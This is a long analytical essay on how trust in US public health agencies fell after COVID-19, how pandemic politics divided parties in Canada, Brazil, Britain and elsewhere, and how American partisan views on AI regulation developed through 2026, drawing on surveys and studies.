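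People's trust in their own doctor has barely changed since 2024. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 87% were confident in August 2026 that their health provider gave trustworthy information, compared with 88% in September 2024. When a reporter asked Marty Makary, then the head of the FDA, why confidence in his agency was falling in 2025, he cited Perlis and colleagues' study. But that study ended in January 2024, and most of the fall it recorded came during the pandemic.

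### The case against the institutions

Critics of the health agencies object less to officials changing their advice when the evidence changed than to how sure those officials had sounded beforehand. The usual example is the early statement that masks did not work for the public, but a better one is probably Fauci's estimates of herd immunity, the share of people who must be immune before an outbreak fades. In December 2020 Fauci told The New York Times that he had been raising his public estimate partly because of new evidence and partly because polls showed that more Americans were willing to be vaccinated, which made him think people were ready to hear a higher figure. In 2024 he told congressional investigators that the rule to stay six feet apart "sort of just appeared".

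Experimental evidence suggests that this kind of management reduces trust. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues showed people in Denmark and the United States different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make them more willing, and it lowered their trust. So an official with bad news about a vaccine had to choose between immediate uptake and later trust.

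The critics' second complaint is that health professionals took political sides. In early June 2020, more than 1,200 health professionals and others signed an open letter about the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. They declined to condemn the protests as risky and called them vital to public health, but added that this was not a permissive stance on all gatherings, particularly protests against stay-at-home orders.

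The signatories had a point about the risk. The protests were outdoors, many protesters wore masks, and a study of more than 300 cities found no sign that the protests had increased infections. But the same argument would have applied to the April protests in Michigan, where many people had stayed in their cars. The signatories distinguished between the two by their causes. They didn't speak for the CDC, but a family that had held a funeral over video that spring was unlikely to care whether they did.

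In an experiment published in 2023, Floyd Zhang told some participants that the scientific journal Nature had endorsed Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who learned this trusted Nature less and were much less likely to request its articles about COVID-19. Biden supporters' trust in the journal hardly rose.

### Great Barrington and the laboratory

Two disputes convinced many conservatives that scientists were suppressing dissent. On 4 October 2020 Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed that people at low risk return to normal life and build up immunity through infection while society protected the old and the sick. Four days later Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, emailed Fauci and others. He called the three "fringe epidemiologists" and wanted a "quick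 and devastating published take down".

Scientists did have serious objections to the Great Barrington Declaration. It never explained well how to protect an elderly person who lived with working adults or relied on nursing home staff. The timing was also unlucky, because the first vaccines arrived ten weeks later. About 300,000 Americans died of COVID-19 between the declaration and late February 2021, and faster spread that winter would probably have killed many more who could otherwise have lived to be vaccinated. But Collins could have made these points in a public debate. In 2023 he admitted that public health officials had attached infinite value to stopping the disease and no value to whether they disrupted people's lives.

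The three were not silenced. They met the health secretary, Alex Azar, the day after they published, and Ron DeSantis later invited them to a public discussion in Florida, though YouTube removed a video of that discussion because the speakers said children did not need masks.

The treatment of the virus's origin is harder to defend. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in The Lancet condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. The statement did not disclose that Peter Daszak, who had organized it, led an organization that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The next month, five virologists wrote in Nature Medicine that they did not believe any laboratory scenario was plausible. Messages released later showed that several of them had seriously considered a laboratory accident weeks before, and that some private doubts lasted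 longer. They say new evidence changed their minds, which may be true, but the paper conveyed very little of their doubt. Until May 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made.

The origin of the virus is still unsettled. The FBI, the Department of Energy and, since January 2025, the CIA have leaned towards a laboratory accident, the last two with low confidence. Other American intelligence agencies leaned towards a natural origin, also with low confidence. In June 2025 a World Health Organization panel said the available evidence favoured a natural origin but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak, partly because China had withheld data. Many virologists think the evidence from a Wuhan animal market is strong. They may well be right, but the scientists who called a laboratory leak a conspiracy theory in early 2020 were still wrong to do so.

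The CDC accepted some of the criticism of its work. Its director, Rochelle Walensky, ordered a review in April 2022, and a senior official from another health agency interviewed about 120 people for it. When she announced the results that August, Walensky said the CDC's performance "did not reliably meet expectations". The review found that the agency had published data too slowly and issued confusing guidance. The CDC said much less about whether officials had claimed more certainty than they had.

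### The case against the politicians

Defenders of the agencies point out that nobody understood the new virus in March 2020, so any honest adviser would have had to change course several times. *From Vaccine Skepticism to Institutional Distrust* calls revised guidance a normal part of science and argues that politicians can present it as evidence of bad faith for their own advantage. It also notes that the distrust was selective, since people could distrust the CDC and still trust the president who oversaw it.

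Some of the CDC's worst moments also came from political interference. In summer 2020, political appointees at the health department pressed the agency to change its weekly scientific reports. That August, under pressure from the administration, the CDC said that people exposed to the virus did not necessarily need a test if they had no symptoms, then reversed this within a month. In September, Trump publicly contradicted the CDC's director on masks and on when vaccines would be available. A voter who saw this might reasonably have trusted the CDC less, but it would be odd to count these events as errors by the agency's scientists.

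The timing of the fall in trust helps somewhat in choosing between the two accounts. *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024* found that the share of adults with high confidence in the CDC fell from 82% in February 2020 to 68% that May and 56% in 2022, then rose to 60% in 2024. More than half of the fall to 2022 had happened by May 2020, before the protest letter, the Great Barrington Declaration or the wider argument about Wuhan, so those disputes cannot have started the decline, though they may have hardened opinions. The early fall fits both accounts, because in those three months the CDC distributed faulty test kits and reversed its advice on masks, while Trump contradicted his own administration's guidance.

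The difference between the parties doesn't prove that politicians caused the loss of trust. Everyone heard the same reversals, but Democrats' confidence in scientists hardly moved. This seems to support the agencies' defenders, because if changing advice had destroyed trust by itself, it should have done so in both parties. However, Democrats had less reason to resent many of the mistakes, such as an excess of caution or a letter supporting protests they agreed with.

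People with medical training also lost trust in the CDC. *Healthcare professionals' trust in health authorities throughout COVID-19*, an analysis of social media posts, found that health workers' trust in the agency was lowest in 2022, when it was consistently below their trust in the FDA or the World Health Organization. The CDC had just cut its recommended isolation period from ten days to five, a change that was widely ridiculed. Health workers who post about the CDC are not typical of their professions, but misinformation probably doesn't explain most of their complaints.

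Another possibility is that Americans were losing trust in institutions and public figures generally. Pew found that confidence fell between 2020 and 2023 in all eight groups it asked about, including police officers, the military and religious leaders. *The surprising truth about trust in science* also describes the American decline as part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions. This probably explains some of the fall in trust in public health agencies, but the CDC's ratings dropped much further than most.

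### "In Covid's Wake" and its critics

*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, makes the fullest case against the institutions. Macedo and Lee do not oppose public health, and they think the vaccines saved many lives. They argue that official pandemic plans from before 2020 had described the evidence for measures such as long closures as weak and had warned of high costs, but that governments dropped those plans within weeks, partly because China seemed to have succeeded with a strict lockdown. Scientists, journalists and universities then treated people who asked about the costs as immoral or ignorant, they say, so officials did not have to answer them.

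Democratic states kept stay-at-home orders and school closures for longer than Republican states, but Macedo and Lee find no clear difference in COVID-19 death rates between the two groups before vaccines were available. After that, states with lower vaccination rates had higher death rates.

Critics have focused on this comparison. New York and New Jersey lost tens of thousands of people in spring 2020, many of them infected before any order took effect, and those deaths raise the Democratic states' totals. Governors also imposed strict rules because their outbreaks were bad, so a simple comparison makes the rules look useless. People also stayed at home without orders, so the states differed less in behaviour than in law. The voter death records from Ohio and Florida support Macedo and Lee on the first year, but the county study of that winter suggests the opposite.

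The critics also reply that the old plans dealt mainly with influenza, and that "weak evidence" in them usually meant nobody had done good studies, not that the measures had been shown to fail. They add that delaying infections became much more valuable once vaccines were close, and nobody could be sure in March 2020 that vaccines would come soon. Some critics also say the book is hard on scientists and easy on Trump, whose administration issued the first federal guidance and then undermined it.

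The state comparison is too crude to show that the restrictions saved few lives. Macedo and Lee are more convincing about how experts and officials treated disagreement, and their critics have said less about that. Officials would have been easier to trust in 2021 if, in summer 2020, they had published their estimates of the harm from school closures, whatever the death rates were.

### Lost powers and lost staff

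State legislatures reacted quickly, and by September 2021 at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently weakened public health powers, according to Kaiser Health News. In 2023 The Washington Post put the number at 30 or more, nearly all with Republican legislatures. Ohio's Republican legislature overrode a veto by Governor Mike DeWine, also a Republican, to give itself the power to cancel health orders. Pennsylvania's voters limited a governor's emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

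Some of these limits are reasonable, because states wrote most of their emergency laws with floods and storms in mind, and few people expected those laws to let one official govern by decree for a year. Several states have gone further and now forbid health officials to require masks, a ban that would apply even in an outbreak of a much deadlier disease.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins found that 57% of the local health departments they surveyed had experienced harassment in the first eleven months of the pandemic. They counted 222 health officials who left their posts in that period, more than a third of whom had been harassed. Amy Acton, Ohio's health director, resigned in June 2020 after protesters, some of them armed, gathered outside her home. On 8 August 2025, a man who blamed a COVID-19 vaccine for his poor health fired hundreds of shots at the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta and killed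 a police officer, David Rose.

### The CDC under Kennedy

In March 2025 HHS announced that it would cut its staff from 82,000 to 62,000, with about 2,400 of the cuts at the CDC. On 9 June Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. He said that conflicts of interest had made it a rubber stamp and that only a clean sweep would restore public confidence. The new members included several critics of COVID-19 policy, among them Kulldorff, a co-author of the Great Barrington Declaration. Bhattacharya was already running the National Institutes of Health.

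In August 2025 the administration fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after the Senate confirmed her. Monarez testified that Kennedy had told her to approve the new committee's recommendations in advance, which he denied. The agency's chief medical officer, Debra Houry, resigned. The CDC did not have another confirmed director until August 2026.

The vaccine advice changed too. In December 2025 the CDC stopped recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn, and the American Academy of Pediatrics told doctors to keep giving it, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* (2026). In January 2026 the administration cut the number of diseases covered by the routine childhood schedule to 11, from 17 the previous autumn. On 10 August Trump signed an executive order calling for further changes, including splitting the combined measles, mumps and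 rubella vaccine into three separate shots. That autumn, KFF found that about half of parents mistakenly believed that spacing out vaccines was healthier for children.

Kennedy predicted that the January changes would rebuild trust in public health. Among people who had heard about them, 53% told KFF that the changes made them trust the federal health agencies less, and 14% said more. Even among Republicans, about half said the changes made no difference.

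### Whether trust follows the party in power

If people trust whichever agencies their own party runs, Democrats should have lost trust in the CDC as soon as Trump took office, and Republicans should have regained it. The first prediction was fairly accurate. In KFF's polls, Democrats' trust in the CDC had fallen from 88% to 70% by April 2025, before Kennedy replaced the vaccine committee or changed the childhood schedule. It fell another 15 points by January 2026, after he had done both, so roughly half of the decline came before the main policy changes. Axios reported that Democrats' ratings of FEMA, the CIA and the IRS also dropped sharply in 2025.

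The Harvard poll suggests that Democrats lost trust later. In March 2025, a month after Kennedy took office, 92% of them still trusted the CDC's recommendations. That share fell to 34% over the following year, which is consistent with a reaction to what the agency did. Kennedy's appointment is also an unusual test of party loyalty because he had campaigned against vaccines for two decades, so people who trusted the CDC less as soon as he took charge may have been judging him rather than his party. In 2019, when Trump was also president, 64% of all adults rated the CDC well, which would have been almost impossible unless at least half of Democrats did.

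The second prediction failed. In September 2026, 32% of Republicans rated the CDC's work as excellent or good, up from 19% in 2024 but less than half the 70% who did in 2019, when Trump was also president. On KFF's vaccine question, Republicans' trust rose by 11 points after Trump returned to office, then fell back by most of that amount. The change of president improved Republican opinion a little, but most of the loss of trust from 2020 and 2021 has lasted.

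A smaller sign of the same effect had appeared earlier. *Politics in Public Health* found that refusal of COVID-19 vaccines tracked Trump's share of a state's vote slightly more closely in the month after Biden's inauguration than before it. Brian Castrucci, who leads the de Beaumont Foundation, told Grabenstein that Republicans' support for the agencies might fall again under the next Democratic president.

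Many Americans distinguish between an agency's staff and its leaders. The Annenberg survey found in February 2026 that 67% were confident in career scientists at the federal health agencies, while 43% were confident in the agencies' leaders. KFF's *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* reports that 63% of adults, including majorities of Democrats and Republicans, had little or no confidence that the agencies could act without outside interference. It suggests that making the agencies more independent could raise trust among people in both parties, whereas other steps that please one party may reduce the other's support for the agencies.

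People can also turn to other sources for health advice. If the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics disagreed about the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns, 42% of people surveyed said they would follow the Academy's advice and 11% the CDC's. Another 32% were not sure, and 16% would follow neither.

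## Countries where the pandemic did and did not divide the parties

American evidence alone can't show whether the pandemic or party leaders divided the parties, because Americans experienced both at once. People in other countries faced the same virus and many of the same measures under different leaders. If such a crisis divides parties by itself, the split should have appeared almost everywhere, but if leaders' choices matter more, it should have appeared mainly where leaders disagreed.

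### Canada in spring 2020

Canada's parties had been moving apart for decades before the pandemic, so their agreement on it was not guaranteed. Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020), in *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, looked for a party split among politicians, places and individuals. They collected 33,142 tweets that members of the federal Parliament had posted since 1 January 2020, and read all 1,260 that mentioned COVID-19. The governing Liberals, the Conservatives and the New Democratic Party (NDP), to the left of the Liberals, put about equal emphasis on distancing and handwashing. In those tweets, no member from any party called the concern exaggerated or the virus no worse than flu.

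The public mostly agreed too. Across 87 municipalities, how often people searched Google for "coronavirus" in March was significantly related to wealth, education and population density, but not to the Conservative share of the vote. In a survey of 2,499 people from 2 to 6 April, supporters of the three parties did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the virus was or how much they practised social distancing.

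That last result adjusts for left-right ideology, which removes any difference between Conservatives and Liberals that exists only because Conservatives are further right. But Merkley and colleagues describe even the unadjusted party differences as very small, and ideology itself made only a modest difference. On a scale of seriousness from 0 to 1, the most left-wing people scored 0.87 and the most right-wing 0.71. The two groups were equally likely to avoid crowds and face-to-face contact.

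That week in early April, Democrats and Republicans in the United States also reported similar distancing, but they already disagreed about the danger.

### Vaccine rules and the trucker protests

Canada's main parties all supported vaccination, but in the election campaign of summer 2021 they began to disagree about whether to require it. The Liberals promised to require vaccination for federal employees and for passengers on planes and trains, and the NDP wanted them to move faster. The Conservatives urged people to get vaccinated but preferred rapid tests for those who refused. The small People's Party opposed both policies, and its share of the vote rose from 1.6% to 4.9%, though it won no seats.

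Most Canadians sided with the government. *Majority of Canadians disagree with ‘freedom convoy’ on vaccine mandates and lockdowns* (van der Linden and Beyer, 2022) reports that 70% supported a vaccine mandate for all adults in early January 2022. That month, a new rule required truck drivers entering from the United States to be vaccinated. Protesters drove to Ottawa, the capital, and blocked its centre for about three weeks, while others blocked border crossings. In Leger's *North American Tracker (February 8, 2022)* (2022), 32% of Canadians supported the protests and 62% opposed them. On 14 February, Justin Trudeau's government invoked the Emergencies Act, which gives it temporary special powers.

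Conservative leaders changed course during these weeks. On 2 February, the party's members of Parliament removed their leader, Erin O'Toole, who had been hesitant about the protests. Pierre Poilievre, who had openly supported the truckers, won the leadership in September. The pollster Mario Canseco (2025) writes that Conservative politicians' visits to the blockades helped them engage their base. On the Liberal side, the member of Parliament Joël Lightbound accused his own party's government on 8 February of having used vaccination to divide people since the election campaign.

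Research Co. (2026) asked Canadians about the protests four years later and sorted the answers by how people had voted in 2025.

| Position, March 2026 | Conservative voters | NDP voters | Liberal voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported the protests and blockades | 52% | 44% | 37% |
| There should have been no COVID-19 mandates or restrictions | 45% | 36% | 33% |
| Using the Emergencies Act was justified | 44% | 66% | 78% |

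Canadian Conservatives and Liberals are 12 points apart on the health measures and 34 points apart on the government's treatment of the protesters. People may misremember their 2022 views, and some have changed party since. Still, these figures suggest that the government's treatment of the protests now divides Canadians much more than the restrictions do. When a public inquiry concluded that the government had met the legal threshold for using the Emergencies Act, 20% of Canadians and 45% of Conservatives disagreed, according to Innovative Research Group.

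Views on the vaccine also split along party lines in Canada, though less than in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Partisanship Colors Views of COVID-19 Handling Across Advanced Economies* reports on surveys in 19 countries in spring 2022. In Canada, 80% of Liberal supporters thought that getting vaccinated was very important to being a good member of society, compared with 51% of everyone else. In the United States, 64% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans thought so. Pew included NDP supporters with Conservatives in the 51% group, so the gap between Liberals and Conservatives was probably more than 29 points. *Estimating the size of “anti-vax” and vaccine hesitant populations* also found Conservative supporters in Canada more hesitant about vaccines, but called the country's party divisions "not sharp".

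Canada provides a good case for blaming official overreach, but the theory of party cues predicts the same result. Leaders of all the large parties had endorsed the vaccine, and a partisan gap still opened once the government began to require it. However, party leaders were also giving opposite cues about the requirement. The mandates may not even have been the convoy protesters' main grievance. Lazar's *The Convoy in its Political Contexts* summarizes a paper for the inquiry by Frédéric Boily, who thought that for many protesters the mandates were an "ideological accelerant" for other complaints, possibly including climate policy.

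### Brazil and Bolsonaro's speeches

Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's far-right president, dismissed the virus more openly than Trump did. He called infections "sniffles" and recommended risky self-medication. In April 2020 he fired his popular health minister, who had promoted distancing. Mayors and governors imposed quarantines anyway, and he attacked them for it. Matias Spektor describes this in Carothers and O'Donohue's *Polarization and the Pandemic* (2020), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace collection of essays on ten countries.

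In *More than Words*, Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata (2021) tested whether President Jair Bolsonaro's words changed what Brazilians did. They measured how much front-page space four leading newspapers gave to his opposition to distancing, and two events stood out in this coverage. On 15 March he joined a street demonstration, took selfies and bumped fists with supporters. On the evening of 24 March, in an address that every television and radio station had to broadcast, he called for a return to normal life and said that, given his history as an athlete, the disease would be a "little flu" for him.

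The economists used location data from about 60 million phones in 3,975 municipalities to calculate the share of phones that stayed within 450 metres of home each day. They then compared municipalities where Bolsonaro's 2018 vote was above the state median with the others in that state. They did this within states because governors set most of the distancing rules, and a governor who disliked Bolsonaro might have tightened them in response to a speech.

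Before the two events, the groups showed no clear difference in trend. From the next day, the share of phones staying near home in the pro-Bolsonaro municipalities was 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points lower than if they had kept pace with the others, and the difference lasted at least ten days. A simpler comparison of all the days before and after 15 March gives a difference of 1.1 points. Bolsonaro's other official addresses in those weeks, which did not attack distancing, had no such effect. Card spending in shops also rose in pro-Bolsonaro places while online spending did not, so at least some of the extra outings were to shops.

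An effect of one or two points is small compared with the national change. The average share of phones staying near home rose from 25% in February to 53% in early April, so people in Bolsonaro's strongholds also stayed at home far more than before. But the two groups differed by only about 14 points in Bolsonaro's vote share. Ajzenman and colleagues estimate that each extra point of his vote share lowered the index by about 0.08 points. If that held across the whole range, a 40-point difference in his vote share between two places would have moved their index values about 3 points apart.

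The method measures only the difference between the two kinds of place, so it cannot show whether Bolsonaro's supporters went out more or his opponents stayed in more because he had alarmed them. Only the first would have spread the virus. The effect appeared mainly in municipalities with a local television broadcaster, active Twitter accounts or many Evangelical Christians, a group that strongly supported him. This suggests that his supporters were responding to what they heard, although these municipalities also differ from others in many other ways.

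The evidence on infections is much weaker. Reported cases rose in pro-Bolsonaro places about six days after the events, but testing was scarce and 95% of the daily counts were zero. The abstract of the 2023 version of *More than Words* doesn't mention the finding on cases. From 2020 to 2022, however, municipalities that had voted more heavily for Bolsonaro recorded significantly more COVID-19 deaths, even after adjustment for many other differences.

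Bolsonaro had less success in turning Brazilians against vaccines. He said he would not get vaccinated, yet by the end of 2021 a larger share of Brazilians than of Americans had received a dose. Brazil had run popular vaccination campaigns for decades, and a president's cue probably matters less where people are already in the habit of getting vaccinated.

### Conservative voters and vaccination in England

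In the United States, it is hard to separate the effect of Republicans' values from the effect of their leaders' messages. This is easier in Britain, because a right-wing government ran the vaccination campaign and the Labour opposition supported it. Britain's outbreak was also severe, so a mild pandemic cannot explain any agreement there.

Klymak and Vlandas (2022), in *Partisanship and Covid-19 vaccination in the UK*, found the reverse of the American pattern. In autumn 2021, an English constituency where the Conservative vote was 10 points higher had a second-dose rate about 3 points higher on average. Most of that difference arose because Conservative areas are older and better off, and after adjustment it fell to less than 1 point. A YouGov survey of individuals also found Conservative voters slightly more likely than others to have been vaccinated.

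So right-wing voters do not necessarily refuse vaccines, and this is quite strong evidence against explaining the American gap by conservative values alone. It is weaker evidence that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, persuaded anyone, since Conservative voters might simply have trusted a government they had elected. Pew's surveys fit that second reading. In all 19 countries, supporters of the governing parties were more likely than others to call vaccination very important. People on the left usually valued it more than people on the right, but in Hungary and Poland, which had right-wing governments, the right valued it more. (The same was true in France, which had a centrist one.)

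Trust in one's own government cannot explain the partisan split in the United States and Brazil in 2020, because Trump and Bolsonaro were both in office that spring and their supporters were the less cautious side. Supporters of governing parties seem to have followed their leaders, whether toward caution or away from it.

### The Carnegie countries

Carothers and O'Donohue concluded in April 2020 that the pandemic had deepened existing party divisions in six of the ten countries they studied: Brazil, Indonesia, Poland, Sri Lanka, Turkey and the United States. They named divisive leadership as the main cause. Leaders could deepen these divisions without denying the threat. Poland's ruling party ignored the opposition's proposals and passed laws in midnight sessions. Turkey's government opened criminal investigations into two opposition mayors who had tried to collect donations for pandemic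 relief.

In the other four countries (Chile, India, Kenya and Thailand), the virus interrupted the usual conflict, but not always for the better. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for national unity, yet some in the media and the public blamed Muslims for spreading the disease, and vigilantes beat some of them. Chile's mass protests stopped largely because people were exhausted and afraid of infection, and Andreas Feldmann, who wrote the essay on Chile, expected the pause to be brief.

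These essays are expert judgments from the first weeks of the pandemic, mostly about countries that Carothers and O'Donohue chose because they were already polarized. They mainly describe conflict between politicians rather than differences in how their supporters behaved.

*Can the Coronavirus Heal Polarization?* (Quarcoo and Kleinfeld, 2020) gave more hopeful examples a few days later. Australia's leaders formed a national cabinet that included politicians from different parties, and South Korea's president appealed to a shared national identity. Both countries later showed some signs of division. By 2022, South Koreans on the left were more likely than those on the right to think vaccination very important, and the share of Australians who thought the pandemic had divided their country had risen steadily since 2020.

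### How far the comparison goes

In the countries with good data, the gaps between parties' supporters were small where party leaders agreed and larger where the leaders openly disagreed. This is evidence against the idea that the crisis divided parties by itself. It does not prove that the leaders caused the gaps, because politicians find it easier to agree when their voters already do.

*Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 12,955 people in seven countries, including Brazil, Israel, Italy and South Korea. Support for a pandemic policy split along political lines when politicians from one side proposed it, while proposals from experts or from both sides together had wider support. Americans were not exceptionally polarized, which suggests that they were no more prone than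 other people to follow their own side but had heard more conflicting messages from politicians. However, the experiment measured opinions about proposals, not behaviour, and experts may be less able to calm a dispute once one party has stopped trusting them.

The countries also differ in ways that no adjustment can remove. Canada had less than half as many COVID-19 deaths per person as the United States, which may have made agreement easier to keep, or may partly have resulted from it. Bolsonaro belonged to no party in 2020, so Brazil divided more over him than over parties. There is also little research outside the richer democracies; Ipekci and colleagues found no eligible studies of polarization and health from Africa, Asia, Latin America or Oceania.

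Even where leaders agreed about the virus and the vaccine, they agreed less about rules. In December 2021 nearly 100 Conservative members of Britain's Parliament voted against Johnson's plan to require a vaccine certificate or a negative test at nightclubs and large events. The plan passed because Labour voted for it.

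## The parties and AI policy from 2019 to August 2026

When American state legislatures began to regulate AI, Democrats and Republicans often voted the same way. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed state legislators and traced the debates over several early bills from this period. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. The response rate was about 2%, and legislators who were curious about AI were probably more likely to reply, so the survey's percentages are only rough. The survey and the bills also predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

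Most of the legislators in both parties were worried about AI. About 65% thought regulation should start then rather than later, and the parties did not differ significantly on this. Given a choice between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable.

### What made AI bills partisan

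Jacobson and colleagues identify four "partisan triggers" that can turn a new issue into a party dispute: how a bill's supporters define the problem, which policy tool they propose, which stakeholders take part, and which existing policy area the bill belongs to.

In their survey, 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to something looser. When ranking seven groups to consult on ethical questions, Republicans gave private companies a much higher priority than Democrats did, but both parties ranked academics second. The partisan gap varied most visibly by policy area. For driverless cars, 28% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. For police use of AI, which touches an older party dispute, the figures were 51% and 18%.

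The effect of problem definitions was clearest in the bills.

| Bill | What it did | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to the public the documents behind software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimously in favour |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers get applicants' consent before using AI to review video interviews | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois, 2021 | Made employers that relied only on AI to choose interviewees report applicants' race and ethnicity | A small group of Republicans against |
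| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing for discrimination and report the results | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Some Republicans in favour |

The two bills that centred on racial discrimination by AI already in use, an Illinois bill and a Colorado insurance bill, both from 2021, lost Republican votes. Colorado's facial recognition bill a year later was arguably stricter than the insurance bill, yet it won over some Republicans who had opposed the earlier one. Six academics testified for the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses, both from the security industry, testified against it. Insurers and chambers of commerce had opposed the insurance bill, civil rights and consumer groups had supported it, and no academics had testified. The two Colorado bills differ in too many ways to tell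 which difference mattered most.

### How Idaho avoided a party fight

Some courts use software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Idaho's bill, HB 118, originally required proof that such software was free of bias. The bill's supporters told a House committee that the software could bring racial bias into the courts. One representative denied that this bias existed. A spokesman for the state's defence lawyers said cash bail was the real injustice and called the bill a "solution in search of a problem".

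The bill narrowly got out of committee. Its Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then dropped the requirement to prove the software unbiased and kept the one that let the public see how it worked, with no exception for trade secrets. Legislators who disagreed about racism could still agree that a court shouldn't rely on a secret formula. The amended bill addressed a less divisive problem and used a milder policy tool.

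The bill's unusual supporters also included the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail. It helped write the bill because those companies lose business when courts release more people without bail. When the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, legislators who had opposed the bill became interested, and the discussion moved from criminal justice to government use of AI in general. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", or looking for the policy area where a proposal will meet the least resistance. Idaho's legislators reached agreement, but they gave up the part of the bill that dealt with bias.

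### Why cooperation became harder

Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could accept a disclosure rule because it cost businesses little and implied that using AI was acceptable, while Democrats could accept it as a first step or because nothing stronger would pass. The parties no longer agreed once someone proposed a stronger rule, as happened in Illinois two years later.

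They also expect that other conditions that helped cooperation will fade. AI has become tied to subjects that the parties already fight over. AI developers, who were nearly alone in opposing the facial recognition bill, have learned to lobby. Industries that AI threatens, such as bail insurance, will adapt or disappear. Politicians may also defer less to academics as the risks feel more concrete.

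All of this is plausible, but the study's data end in 2022. Its evidence for the later narrowing comes from other research and from events such as the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The study also covers only bills that became law, so it omits any that failed because of party conflict. This probably makes the early years look more cooperative than they were.

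### Concern about AI by party

In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Tech Brew, 2025). The gap had closed by June 2025, as Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. The table adds two sources that also use repeated survey questions, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

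| Position | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 2023 | 46% | 59% | 13 (Republicans higher) |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Pew) | 2024 | 54% | 70% | 16 (Republicans higher) |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Pew) | February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
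| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly (Pew) | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 1 (Republicans higher) |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly (Pew) | February 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative (Annenberg) | February–March 2026 | 45% | 38% | 7 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative (Annenberg) | June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
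| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |

Democrats' concern had been rising since 2023 while Republicans' had fallen, so the near-tie of June 2025 may just have been the point where the two trends crossed, rather than a sign of agreement. The Annenberg results give this some support, since Democrats were slightly more pessimistic in both 2026 surveys, though on a different question.

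The change in confidence in the government is easier to interpret, because Biden was president in 2024 and Trump in 2026, and each party had less confidence when the other held the White House. Democrats' trust in the CDC similarly fell after Trump returned. The parties' opinions of AI companies also diverged. The Washington Times (2026) reported the same divergence in an annual survey of corporate reputations, in which the parties had rated AI companies about equally in 2024. Many Democrats may now associate these companies with the Trump administration, which has championed them.

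The gap also depends on which harm people have in mind, as the idea of problem definitions would predict. In the summer Annenberg survey, Democrats were 21 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm the environment and 16 points more likely to expect it to harm jobs, but only 9 points more likely to expect harm to privacy or to children's safety online. The news people read may reinforce this pattern. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort articles from 2022 to 2024 by the risks they described. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users of AI, and left-leaning outlets wrote most about its social, economic and environmental effects.

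### Agreement on a remedy

Majorities of both parties wanted the government to do more about AI. In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates stronger safeguards, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of AI models before release, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. In a poll reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) found that majorities of both parties supported rules on deepfakes and on AI that makes decisions in areas such as banking and healthcare.

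But two people who both say the government has done too little may want different things. One may be worried about chatbots that talk to children, and the other about electricity bills or a catastrophe. In June 2026 the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren and the Republican senator Josh Hawley signed a letter demanding that data centres disclose their energy use. The consultancy Penta Group, in *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* (2026), points out that they had not agreed on what should happen after that.

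Republican and Democratic voters also differ on whom they trust to regulate AI. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

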